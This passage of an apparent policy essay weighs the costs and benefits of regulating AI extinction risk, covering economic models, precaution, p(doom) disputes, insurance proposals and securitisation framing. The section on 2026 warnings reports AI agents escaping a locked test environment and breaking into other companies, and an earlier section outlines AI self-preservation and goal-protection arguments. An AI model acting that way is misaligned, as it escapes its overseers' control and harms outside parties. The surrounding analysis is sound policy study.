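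The table also shows that a rule can cost too much even when extinction is possible, since the population and the value placed on each life are finite. On two of the five estimates, a $200 billion rule would fail a cost-benefit test or come close to failing. This counts against a common complaint, made in Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (2026), that existential framing "distorts the arithmetic" by making almost any cost tolerable.

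The calculation leaves out people outside the United States, who outnumber Americans by about 23 to one and would also die in an extinction. The mathematician Timothy Gowers counts everyone in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Discussing a colleague's plan to recruit mathematicians to AI safety, he values a cut of 0.1 per cent in the probability of extinction at over eight million expected lives. Neither calculation includes people not yet born, who could outnumber the living many times over, or disasters short of extinction, such as one that killed a tenth of the population.

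Those omissions make the rule look worse than it is, but others make it look better. The $150 billion covers lost output but not the lives that a delayed medicine would have saved. The rule might also create risks, for instance by letting a less careful foreign developer take the lead. If that raised the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 50,000, it would cost Americans the equivalent of $88 billion a year, more than the entire cost of compliance.

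### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. It seemed to show that cost-benefit calculations can't be applied to the worst dangers.

Let consumption today be 1 and future consumption be C, which is uncertain. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to the poor than to the rich, and economists often write its value as C^(−η), where a larger η means that the value falls faster as people get richer. The amount someone would give up today for one extra unit in the future, whatever that future turns out to be like, is then

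M = β × E[C^(−η)]

Here β discounts the future, and E stands for the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

When η is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much as it is now if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth, and 1,000,000 times as much if it falls to a thousandth. If the chances of these falls are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, they add 1, 10 and 100 to the average value, M. If the pattern continues, each further fall adds more than the one before, so M has no upper limit.

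Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink too slowly for those outcomes to be ignored. With a bell curve, the probabilities shrink much faster and M stays finite. Weitzman pointed out that someone who assumes a bell curve can still end up with a fat tail. If they have to estimate the curve's spread from limited data, they cannot rule out that the true spread is much wider than the data suggest, and that possibility fattens the tail.

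Weitzman then set a floor under consumption and tied it to the value per statistical life. This makes M finite, but its size depends mostly on where the floor lies, and there is hardly any evidence on that. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People who drive to a restaurant accept a small chance of death for a modest pleasure, so they evidently don't treat death as infinitely bad.

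The AI calculation avoids an infinite result because it counts each death as $13 million, which caps the loss at $4.4 quadrillion. Weitzman's argument is still useful as a warning that an assumption about the worst case, even one that looks like a technical detail, can determine the whole result.

### Models of growth and extinction

Break-even analysis takes the cost of a rule as given. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, instead built the choice between growth and survival into a model, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). AI makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year of using it carries a chance δ of extinction. A planner decides how many years, T, to run the AI before switching it off for good, after which people live on the level of consumption they have reached. The planner maximises

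e^(−δT) × u(c)

This is the probability of surviving T years multiplied by the utility of the consumption, c, that people have by then. Another year of AI raises consumption by g and loses everything with probability δ. The planner should therefore continue as long as

g/δ > v(c)

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones sets v at 6 to begin with, in line with ordinary estimates of the value of life. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for further consumption.

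Let g be 10 per cent and δ be 1 per cent, so that g/δ is 10. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption (η equal to 1), the planner stops after 40 years, when v reaches 10. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If η is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, and the planner never starts under either value of η. Doubling the yearly risk can therefore cut the planner's use of AI from 40 years to none, and the highest forecast in the table above is nearly 50 times the lowest.

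Jones also considers an AI that lengthens lives, which changes the result a good deal. Someone who already has plenty gains little from more consumption, but extra years keep their value. A woman who has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year and discounts the future by 1 per cent a year has 50 discounted years of life ahead of her (1 divided by the combined 2 per cent). If AI halves her yearly chance of dying, she has about 67. She would accept a one-off risk of death of up to 25 per cent in exchange, because a 75 per cent chance of 67 years is worth about the same to her as 50 years. An assessment that counts AI's benefits only as economic output would leave out the value of these extra years.

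The planner in that model cannot pay to make AI safer. Jones considers such spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which compares AI with COVID-19. During the pandemic the United States in effect gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, and many experts consider the danger from AI at least that large. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average yearly output per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5 per cent of output annually, if the spending worked.

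The model makes this condition precise. If x is spending and V is the money value of survival, the government should spend up to the point where

−δ′(x) × V = 1

which means that the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year is justified over a wide range of assumptions, even if future generations count for nothing. For the US that is around $300 billion. The weak point is δ′(x), the effect of spending on risk, because nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of extinction.

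Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how fast to adopt a dangerous technology. In their model, the technology raises growth but may turn out to be harmful, and some industries that adopt it cannot go back. The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think it is that the technology is harmful. Suppose they initially see a 20 per cent chance that it is harmful, and that a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8 per cent.

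Waiting is therefore valuable, and it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Unregulated firms adopt too fast because they don't bear all the damage. A uniform tax helps but usually isn't enough, because the danger differs between industries.

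The case for going slowly is weaker if the dangerous systems have not been built yet, because years without disaster from today's AI would then reveal little about them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a more practical difficulty in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating harm from frontier AI. The best policy in the model depends on thresholds of damage, and they ask how anyone would estimate the damage in advance.

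Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the most direct case that ordinary cost-benefit methods are enough. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), they apply the usual value per statistical life to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that the US government spends far too little on preventing such catastrophes, even if it cares only about Americans alive today. They discuss measures costing up to about $400 billion that would reduce the risk of global catastrophe over a decade by a tenth of a percentage point. At $13 million a life, reducing the risk of extinction by that amount would be worth about $4.4 trillion to Americans.

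Shulman and Thornley sympathise with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. But they advise governments not to base policy on it, because it could demand sacrifices that voters would never accept. They argue that a standard cost-benefit analysis would deliver most of what longtermists want anyway. If they are right, people who take extinction seriously have good reason to ask for such an analysis, which is the opposite of what securitisation theory would suggest.

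### Arguments for setting the calculation aside

Anyone who thinks the probabilities are worthless may prefer maximin, a rule that doesn't use them. Under maximin, the best option is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. If unrestricted AI could end in extinction, and restricted AI could at worst mean slower growth, maximin favours restriction however unlikely extinction is.

The maximin rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, would stop people from crossing the road, since the worst outcome is death. John Rawls, the philosopher who made the rule famous, defended it only in special circumstances, which Stephen Gardiner turned into a test for precaution in 2006. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The threat must also be realistic.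 Advanced AI plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a patient with an incurable disease cares very much about what AI might add to the guaranteed minimum.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the general precautionary principle but has proposed a narrower version for catastrophes. Under his catastrophic-harm precautionary principle, regulators count the expected harm of a catastrophe even when it is improbable, and they may spend more than that amount to prevent it. If they cannot assign probabilities, they may choose to eliminate the worst case, provided that this doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. Because regulators must still consider costs, the principle works as an amendment to cost-benefit analysis.

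Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI against the possibility of extinction. They concede that most experts who warn of extinction don't call it highly probable, and base their case on the size and irreversibility of the harm.

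John McGinnis, also a legal scholar, reached the opposite conclusion by counting costs. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2024), he argued that the danger is speculative, whereas regulation would delay large benefits, including help against other catastrophes, and could let hostile states get ahead. Druzin and colleagues answer such arguments by saying that a lack of scientific certainty cannot justify inaction when delay may be irreversible. This is a good reply to the claim that the danger is speculative, but it is much weaker against the point about hostile states. If holding back also carried a small chance of irreversible disaster, the same duty would forbid holding back.

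Sunstein has long objected that strong forms of precaution forbid every course of action, because every course carries some risk. Maximin also gives no guidance if both restricting AI and permitting it could conceivably end in extinction, because their worst outcomes are then equal.

Sunstein also coined the term "probability neglect" for reacting to how bad an outcome is while ignoring how likely it is. In an experiment published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. To avoid losing $20, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, roughly in line with the expected loss. For a more frightening outcome, a painful electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10 for the same increase in probability.

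Ignoring differences in probability is sometimes reasonable, though. A reader commenting on Richard Hanania's essay *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of extinction call for much the same policy. That is right if the measure is cheap and removes a fair share of the danger, because both figures are then well above the break-even point. The claim fails for expensive measures and for estimates such as 0.01 per cent.

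Pascal-type reasoning goes wrong in another way. It includes the probability of extinction but multiplies it by so large a loss that the probability makes no practical difference. It is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a minute chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. Supporters of almost any measure could claim that it does this, and nobody could check. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this logic would make preventing extinction everyone's top priority all the time. The complaint about distorted arithmetic is fair here, but it applies only to one way of counting future people, not to the $13 million calculation.

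### The dispute over stated probabilities

Every method except maximin needs a probability, so the results depend heavily on whether the published probabilities mean anything. People who work on AI safety call the estimate p(doom), for "probability of doom". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, considers 10 per cent "not unreasonable". He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026).

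Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no other event is similar enough to stand in for one. The second is to calculate it from a reliable theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which would deserve trust if the forecaster had a good record.

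They then argue that a track record cannot show whether someone forecasts rare disasters well. Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. G could overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Being 95 per cent sure that F would outscore G would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The break-even yearly chance of 1 in 22,000 adds up to about 0.35 per cent by 2100, which is in the range where a track record cannot distinguish a good forecaster from one who exaggerates.

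The two critics reposted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, because they thought p(doom) estimates were driving policy more than ever. In a new preface, they write that the estimates have become no more rigorous and that their main effect is to make vague fears look like measurements, though they don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead.

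Hegemon's *We're all going to die?* (2026) distinguishes risk, where past cases give a distribution, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases, and warns that percentages create an illusion of precision. Valentine's *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (2026) points out that the public mostly meets probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, which come from established procedures. Someone who hears a researcher give a 20 per cent chance of extinction will assume that a similar procedure produced the figure.

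Defenders of these estimates reply that a probability can express confidence without being a measurement. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, groups extinction from AI with other one-off questions, such as whether people will land on Mars before 2050. He thinks it sensible to give probabilities for all of them, since the alternative is to express the same beliefs in vaguer words. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, which responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that everyone makes claims about the future, including critics who use words like "negligible". It recommends asking how much risk a policymaker is willing to accept.

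The break-even sum provides the best version of this reply. A government that rejects the $50 billion rule because the benefits are too small is acting as if the rule would cut the yearly danger by less than 1 in 88,000. That is a judgement about probability, even if nobody wrote down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also make such a judgement when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their appeal to legitimacy is a stronger argument. It holds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government has to act on some probability, but that doesn't entitle it to impose heavy costs based on its own guess.

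In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would keep the numerical estimates but ask for more of them. He cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. He suspects that some of this 250-fold gap comes from confusing ignorance with chance.

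Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides alone, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls Belief is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, so Plausibility, the probability that the contrary evidence doesn't rule out, is 4/6.

When this method is applied to AI, an expert states three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 claims to know a great deal, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 admits to knowing almost nothing. Both give a probability of 25 per cent, because the evidence on each side is in the same proportion. A policymaker would want to know which expert they were hearing from. But the extra numbers don't decide the policy,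 which now depends on where the burden of proof lies. An official who wants proof of danger before acting will look at Belief, which is 0.001 in the ignorant expert's case, while one who wants proof of safety will look at Plausibility, which is 0.997.

### Pricing a catastrophe that has never happened

A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal proposes that analysts examine the actual paths to catastrophe instead of asking about extinction. It argues that extinction is the wrong standard because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. The arithmetic supports this approach. An event that killed a tenth of Americans would be a $442 trillion loss, so a $50 billion rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance of that event by about 1 in 8,800. If such an event is more than ten times as likely as extinction, and the rule reduces both risks by the same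 proportion, preventing the lesser disaster accounts for more of the rule's benefit.

*Dark Speculation* is an attempt to make such disasters countable. Insurers often treat losses as a random series of events, each with its own cost:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If an event that costs $240 billion happens on average once in 200 years, the expected loss is $1.2 billion a year. For frontier AI, analysts do not know how often the events would happen or what they would cost, and they cannot list the possible events.

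Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but never seen, and those that have happened. An analyst who relies on history sees only the last group, and will underestimate the danger if the worst is still to come. They propose repeatedly having one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. In their mathematical model, this gives better estimates than history alone. The method should also restrain panic, because an underwriter can give an implausible story a low probability. The teams' independence matters, presumably because people who have spent weeks on a vivid scenario find it hard to call it unlikely.

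The US government already does something similar for terrorism, and Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying it for AI in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set up a programme in which the government shares extreme terrorism losses with private insurers. Every year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers to estimate the property damage, economic losses and disability claims, and how much they, other insurers and the government would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The estimate for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion.

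Nearly all relevant insurers take part, because the law requires it, and the programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. Carpenter and his co-authors answer two objections. The first is that AI disasters might be global and set off one another, which would make them harder to model than a bomb in one city. They reply that many of the losses, such as those from a cyberattack or a bioweapon, would resemble losses that insurers already study, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in autumn 2001. The second is that official disaster scenarios could spread alarm and stifle innovation. They expect the opposite, because underwriting tends to weed out the least plausible scenarios.

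The proposal would cost little enough to be worth trying, but it would fill only part of the gap. The Treasury asks what an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and for AI the likelihood is the disputed number. *Dark Speculation* proposes asking underwriters for probabilities, but their estimates of an unprecedented danger are open to the same doubts as any other forecaster's.

Other proposals rely on markets or better records. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Developers would pay more interest if an independent index rated their safety practices as weak. Investors would then have a reason to judge the danger carefully, though a bond cannot price extinction, because nobody would be left to settle it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to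 Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the other obstacles depend on a lack of data about how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It recommends a federal incident database modelled on the one for aviation.

In a new project that Harford describes, AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of a disaster on the largest of these scales at less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. Because small losses can be observed, it will in time be possible to check how well the forecasters predict the smaller disasters. That record will also help in judging their forecasts of large disasters if these come about in the same way as small ones, but it may be of little use for judging the risk of extinction if that would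 require a kind of system that has not yet caused even a small accident.

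## How AI came to be described as an existential threat, and who disputes it

For about half a century, few people other than specialists discussed the idea that AI could end humanity. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, until it far surpassed human intelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made this part of a longer argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out step by step.

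People find it hard to say exactly what they want, so they may give an AI system the wrong goal, much as King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Whatever its goal, the system will usually have reason to keep itself running, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing the goal, since all of these help it succeed. If it is also far more capable than people, they may be unable to correct the mistake. None of this requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

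Elon Musk was calling AI "our biggest existential threat" by 2014, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recall in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic papers on the subject. Governments were slower to describe AI this way. Kayser-Bril (2026) notes in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 don't include societal collapse in their lists of AI risks.

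### The extinction statement of 2023

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave the specialists a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It warned of losing "control of our civilization". No laboratory stopped, although *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed the letter.

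On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

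The organisers wanted to reach the public as well as governments. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes their director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the statement was also meant to show people who took the danger seriously how many others did too. An announcement posted the same day, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people can support in public without seeming extreme.

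Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the statement as threat-based macrosecuritisation because it names extinction as the danger and humanity as the thing to protect, and compares AI with nuclear war. That classification seems too strong, because securitisation also requires a readiness to break normal rules. The statement specifies no particular measure, so a signatory could want anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban.

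Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). In the same passage, she said that AI would improve healthcare and raise productivity. She asked Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible; the Commission had proposed it two years earlier. She also wanted a global panel of experts on AI's risks "and its benefits for humanity", and voluntary commitments from companies until the Act came into force. She offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's supercomputers to train their models.

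A leader who put survival first would be unlikely to give start-ups the means to build more AI. Kayser-Bril reads the speech as a victory for the industry, because von der Leyen praised voluntary rules soon after quoting the warning and later pushed to weaken the AI Act. But he leaves out that she asked for the Act to be adopted quickly. The speech is slight evidence against the prediction that talk of extinction replaces talk of benefits, at least when the speaker already has a law to promote.

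### The warnings of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to "harden".

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). The signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI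 research. The tools were for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The letter opens with the "dramatically better future" that AI could bring. It warns that AI's abilities may grow beyond what people can understand or control, but does not mention extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and argued that this vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how bad things might get. He also relayed an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. Some of those who did not sign may never have heard of the letter.

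Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, thought the employees' letter, which mentions AI's benefits in its first sentence, was far too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes. Soares is in effect asking for the lexical ranking that securitisation theory describes, in which the benefits have to wait until people are safe.

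Politicians soon adapted the letter to their own concerns. The US congressman Gottheimer (2026) connected it with national security and critical infrastructure in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), sponsors of three state AI laws went further than the employees had by saying that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

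In September, an Anthropic engineer named Jacob Coxon resigned in a public post on X. The post accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as the news outlet GZERO Media reports, but did not propose what to do about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10 per cent. When someone asked Coxon how it would happen, he mentioned a new virus or attacks on critical infrastructure.

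A few days later, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for slower development in both the United States and China, though he admitted that slowing development in both countries would be difficult. Altman and Musk supported him, but President Trump rejected the idea because the United States might lose its lead. Amodei had also claimed that swarms of agents might become capable of taking over the entire internet. He described a more specific danger than Coxon did and asked for more specific measures.

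The warnings that attracted the most powerful signatories either named extinction or requested a measure, but not both. Altman and Amodei did not sign the letter of March 2023, which expressed fear for civilisation and made a demand that would have stopped their work. They did sign the May statement, which named extinction but demanded nothing in particular. Amodei signed the 2026 letter, which made a request but did not name extinction. These omissions help make such texts hard to weigh, because an analyst cannot estimate costs when no measure is proposed, or identify a clear benefit when a measure's purpose is vague. The tools that employees requested in the 2026 letter would probably be cheap to develop but could be very expensive to use, and the letter leaves the decision about using them for later.

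### A count of words in 25 texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells have made the most systematic study of how such language works. They analysed 25 American texts, which they call speech acts, including articles from CNN and the *New York Times* as well as government and technical documents. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from securitisation theory, added others after reading the texts once, and then used software to count the codes.

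The researchers mainly compare President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. Regulation accounted for 20.3 per cent of all codings in the order and 3.3 per cent in the report. Militarisation accounted for 1.6 per cent in the order and 10.7 per cent in the report, which also referred to China 696 times. They call the order risk-based and the report threat-based, and suggest that each document reflects the mandate of the body that wrote it.

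They also consider whether the president's party matters, since most of the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. But a Trump order from 2020 mostly used the language of risk, and they leave the question open. Two of the 25 texts had no security language.

Their counts for "benefit" are most relevant to the weighing of costs and benefits. The table shows them alongside the counts for "regulation" and "militarisation", with the rate per hundred appearances of each code.

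| | "Risk" | "Threat" | "Adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total appearances | 1,135 | 383 | 255 |
| With "benefit" | 40 (3.5 per hundred) | 6 (1.6) | 0 |
| With "regulation" | 66 (5.8) | 7 (1.8) | 1 (0.4) |
| With "militarisation" | 27 (2.4) | 11 (2.9) | 18 (7.1) |

The code "benefit" would have appeared about 13 times with "threat" and 9 times with "adversary" if it had accompanied them as often as it accompanied "risk". It appeared less often than that, which fits the theory, and "regulation" shows a similar decline.

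The 255 appearances of "adversary" are clustered in a few documents, and one long report on rivalry with China could supply most of them. A standard significance test would make the zero look very unlikely to arise by chance, but it assumes that the appearances are independent. Someone whose job is to write about adversaries may also have no reason to mention benefits in the same passage. The two researchers chose government texts that dealt with security, technological risks or emerging threats, which excludes officials who wrote about AI mainly as a source of growth. They don't report having a second coder check their work. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the study.

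The code most relevant to existential framing is "catastrophic", which appeared with "benefit" five times. The article gives no total for "catastrophic", so there is no comparable rate. A rougher measure is to count how often each code appeared with any of seven others and take the share that were with "benefit". That share is 8.8 per cent for "risk", 4.6 per cent for "catastrophic" and 3.9 per cent for "threat". Catastrophic language therefore looks more like threat language than risk language, but five more passages would be enough to reverse that. A convincing study would need a much larger random sample and would follow the same bodies as their language changed.

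### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Most of the technical organisations in the study focused on protecting humanity. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and asked for international governance that would also secure AI's benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, instead gave priority to protecting the nation.

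Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, predicts that AI will greatly surpass human abilities within a few years. It mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI itself poses to humanity. He concludes that the United States must win this race, and expects the government to run the effort. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore classify the essay as national securitisation, with the United States standing for the whole "free world".

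Aschenbrenner takes the danger from AI seriously and argues that the national approach would reduce it, because safety takes time that only a country in the lead can spare. The United States could devote an extra six months to safety research at the critical stage if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by only one or two months.

Critics doubt that a government would use the lead in this way. Once officials believe that supremacy is a condition of survival, every month spent on safety looks like a danger. The belief can also create the race that officials think they are in, because rivals respond to it. Aschenbrenner briefly dismisses a pause, although his own forecast gives a reason to consider one. If building such systems takes an enormous national effort, states could avoid the danger by not making that effort. In a 2023 doctoral thesis, Sears found that rivalry between great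 powers was the main reason earlier attempts to protect humanity had failed.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that nobody has shown that China would agree to stop, and that security officials may be the only people in Washington with the power to act. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the outcome depends more on the measures than on whom they are meant to protect. A government that fears China might make AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, which would also keep the models away from criminals. The same fear could lead it to attack a rival's data centres.

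### Why the description spreads

There are four common explanations for why the idea that AI is an existential threat has spread: people may believe it, companies may profit from it, some groups may use it to control the political agenda, and the media may reward it. These explanations lead to different predictions, but they can all be true at once. For example, a researcher who is frightened of AI can work for a company that benefits from the publicity.

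| Explanation | What one would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | People say the same in private and warn even when it costs them | Internal messages that dismiss the danger |
| Commercial advantage | Warnings increase before companies raise money or launch products | Companies keep warning after it has hurt their sales or led to costly rules |
| Control of the agenda | Warnings increase when legislators are working on other AI problems | The people who warn also support rules on those problems |
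| Media incentives | Extinction gets more coverage than incidents that did real damage | Coverage follows the size of the harm |

Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published on the same day as the extinction statement, asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. GZERO Media gives a more recent commercial explanation, that Anthropic and OpenAI benefit if their products seem all-powerful because they are preparing to sell shares to the public. In its account, a slower pace would also suit them while they struggle to finance and build data centres.

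Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with the tobacco industry, whose executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk up future dangers to make present ones seem small and themselves seem the only people able to manage the technology. Historians can document the tobacco meeting, but Kayser-Bril offers no such record for AI and infers the motive from who gained. His comparison also raises a difficulty, because playing down danger served tobacco companies very well. Swoboda and colleagues point out that alarming the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. They add that OpenAI whistleblowers complained in 2024 of agreements that kept staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which suggests that the company wanted less talk of danger.

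The Center for AI Safety's supporters said openly that they wanted to change what people could discuss. This is evidence of agenda-setting, which is a normal aim for a campaign. The accusation that the campaign pushed other subjects aside needs separate evidence.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate media incentives by comparing two events of 2026. The break-ins by AI agents over the summer got a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation got, by their estimate, orders of magnitude more attention. They explain that hacks are in the news every day and that these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is "visceral". Only about half a per cent of Americans tell Gallup that AI or computer technology is the country's most important problem, although many express concern when asked about AI. The comparison between the two events is plausible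 but rough, because by September campaigners were also readier to speak to journalists, and people had learned that executives who considered extinction fairly likely were building the technology anyway.

Coxon's resignation is evidence of his own sincerity, but it is little help in explaining why a company endorses a letter. Settling that question would require company records from before and after such decisions.

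### Whether it distracts from present harms

AI systems already discriminate, invade privacy and spread false information. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms, and that people who invest heavily in AI companies are among those who encourage such talk. Bristow and colleagues also report the complaint that wealthy experts fear extinction because it is one of the few AI harms that would affect them. In cost-benefit terms, the critics are pointing to an opportunity cost. If a legislature has time for only one AI law a year and passes one on extinction, it fails to prevent the discrimination that a different law would have prevented.

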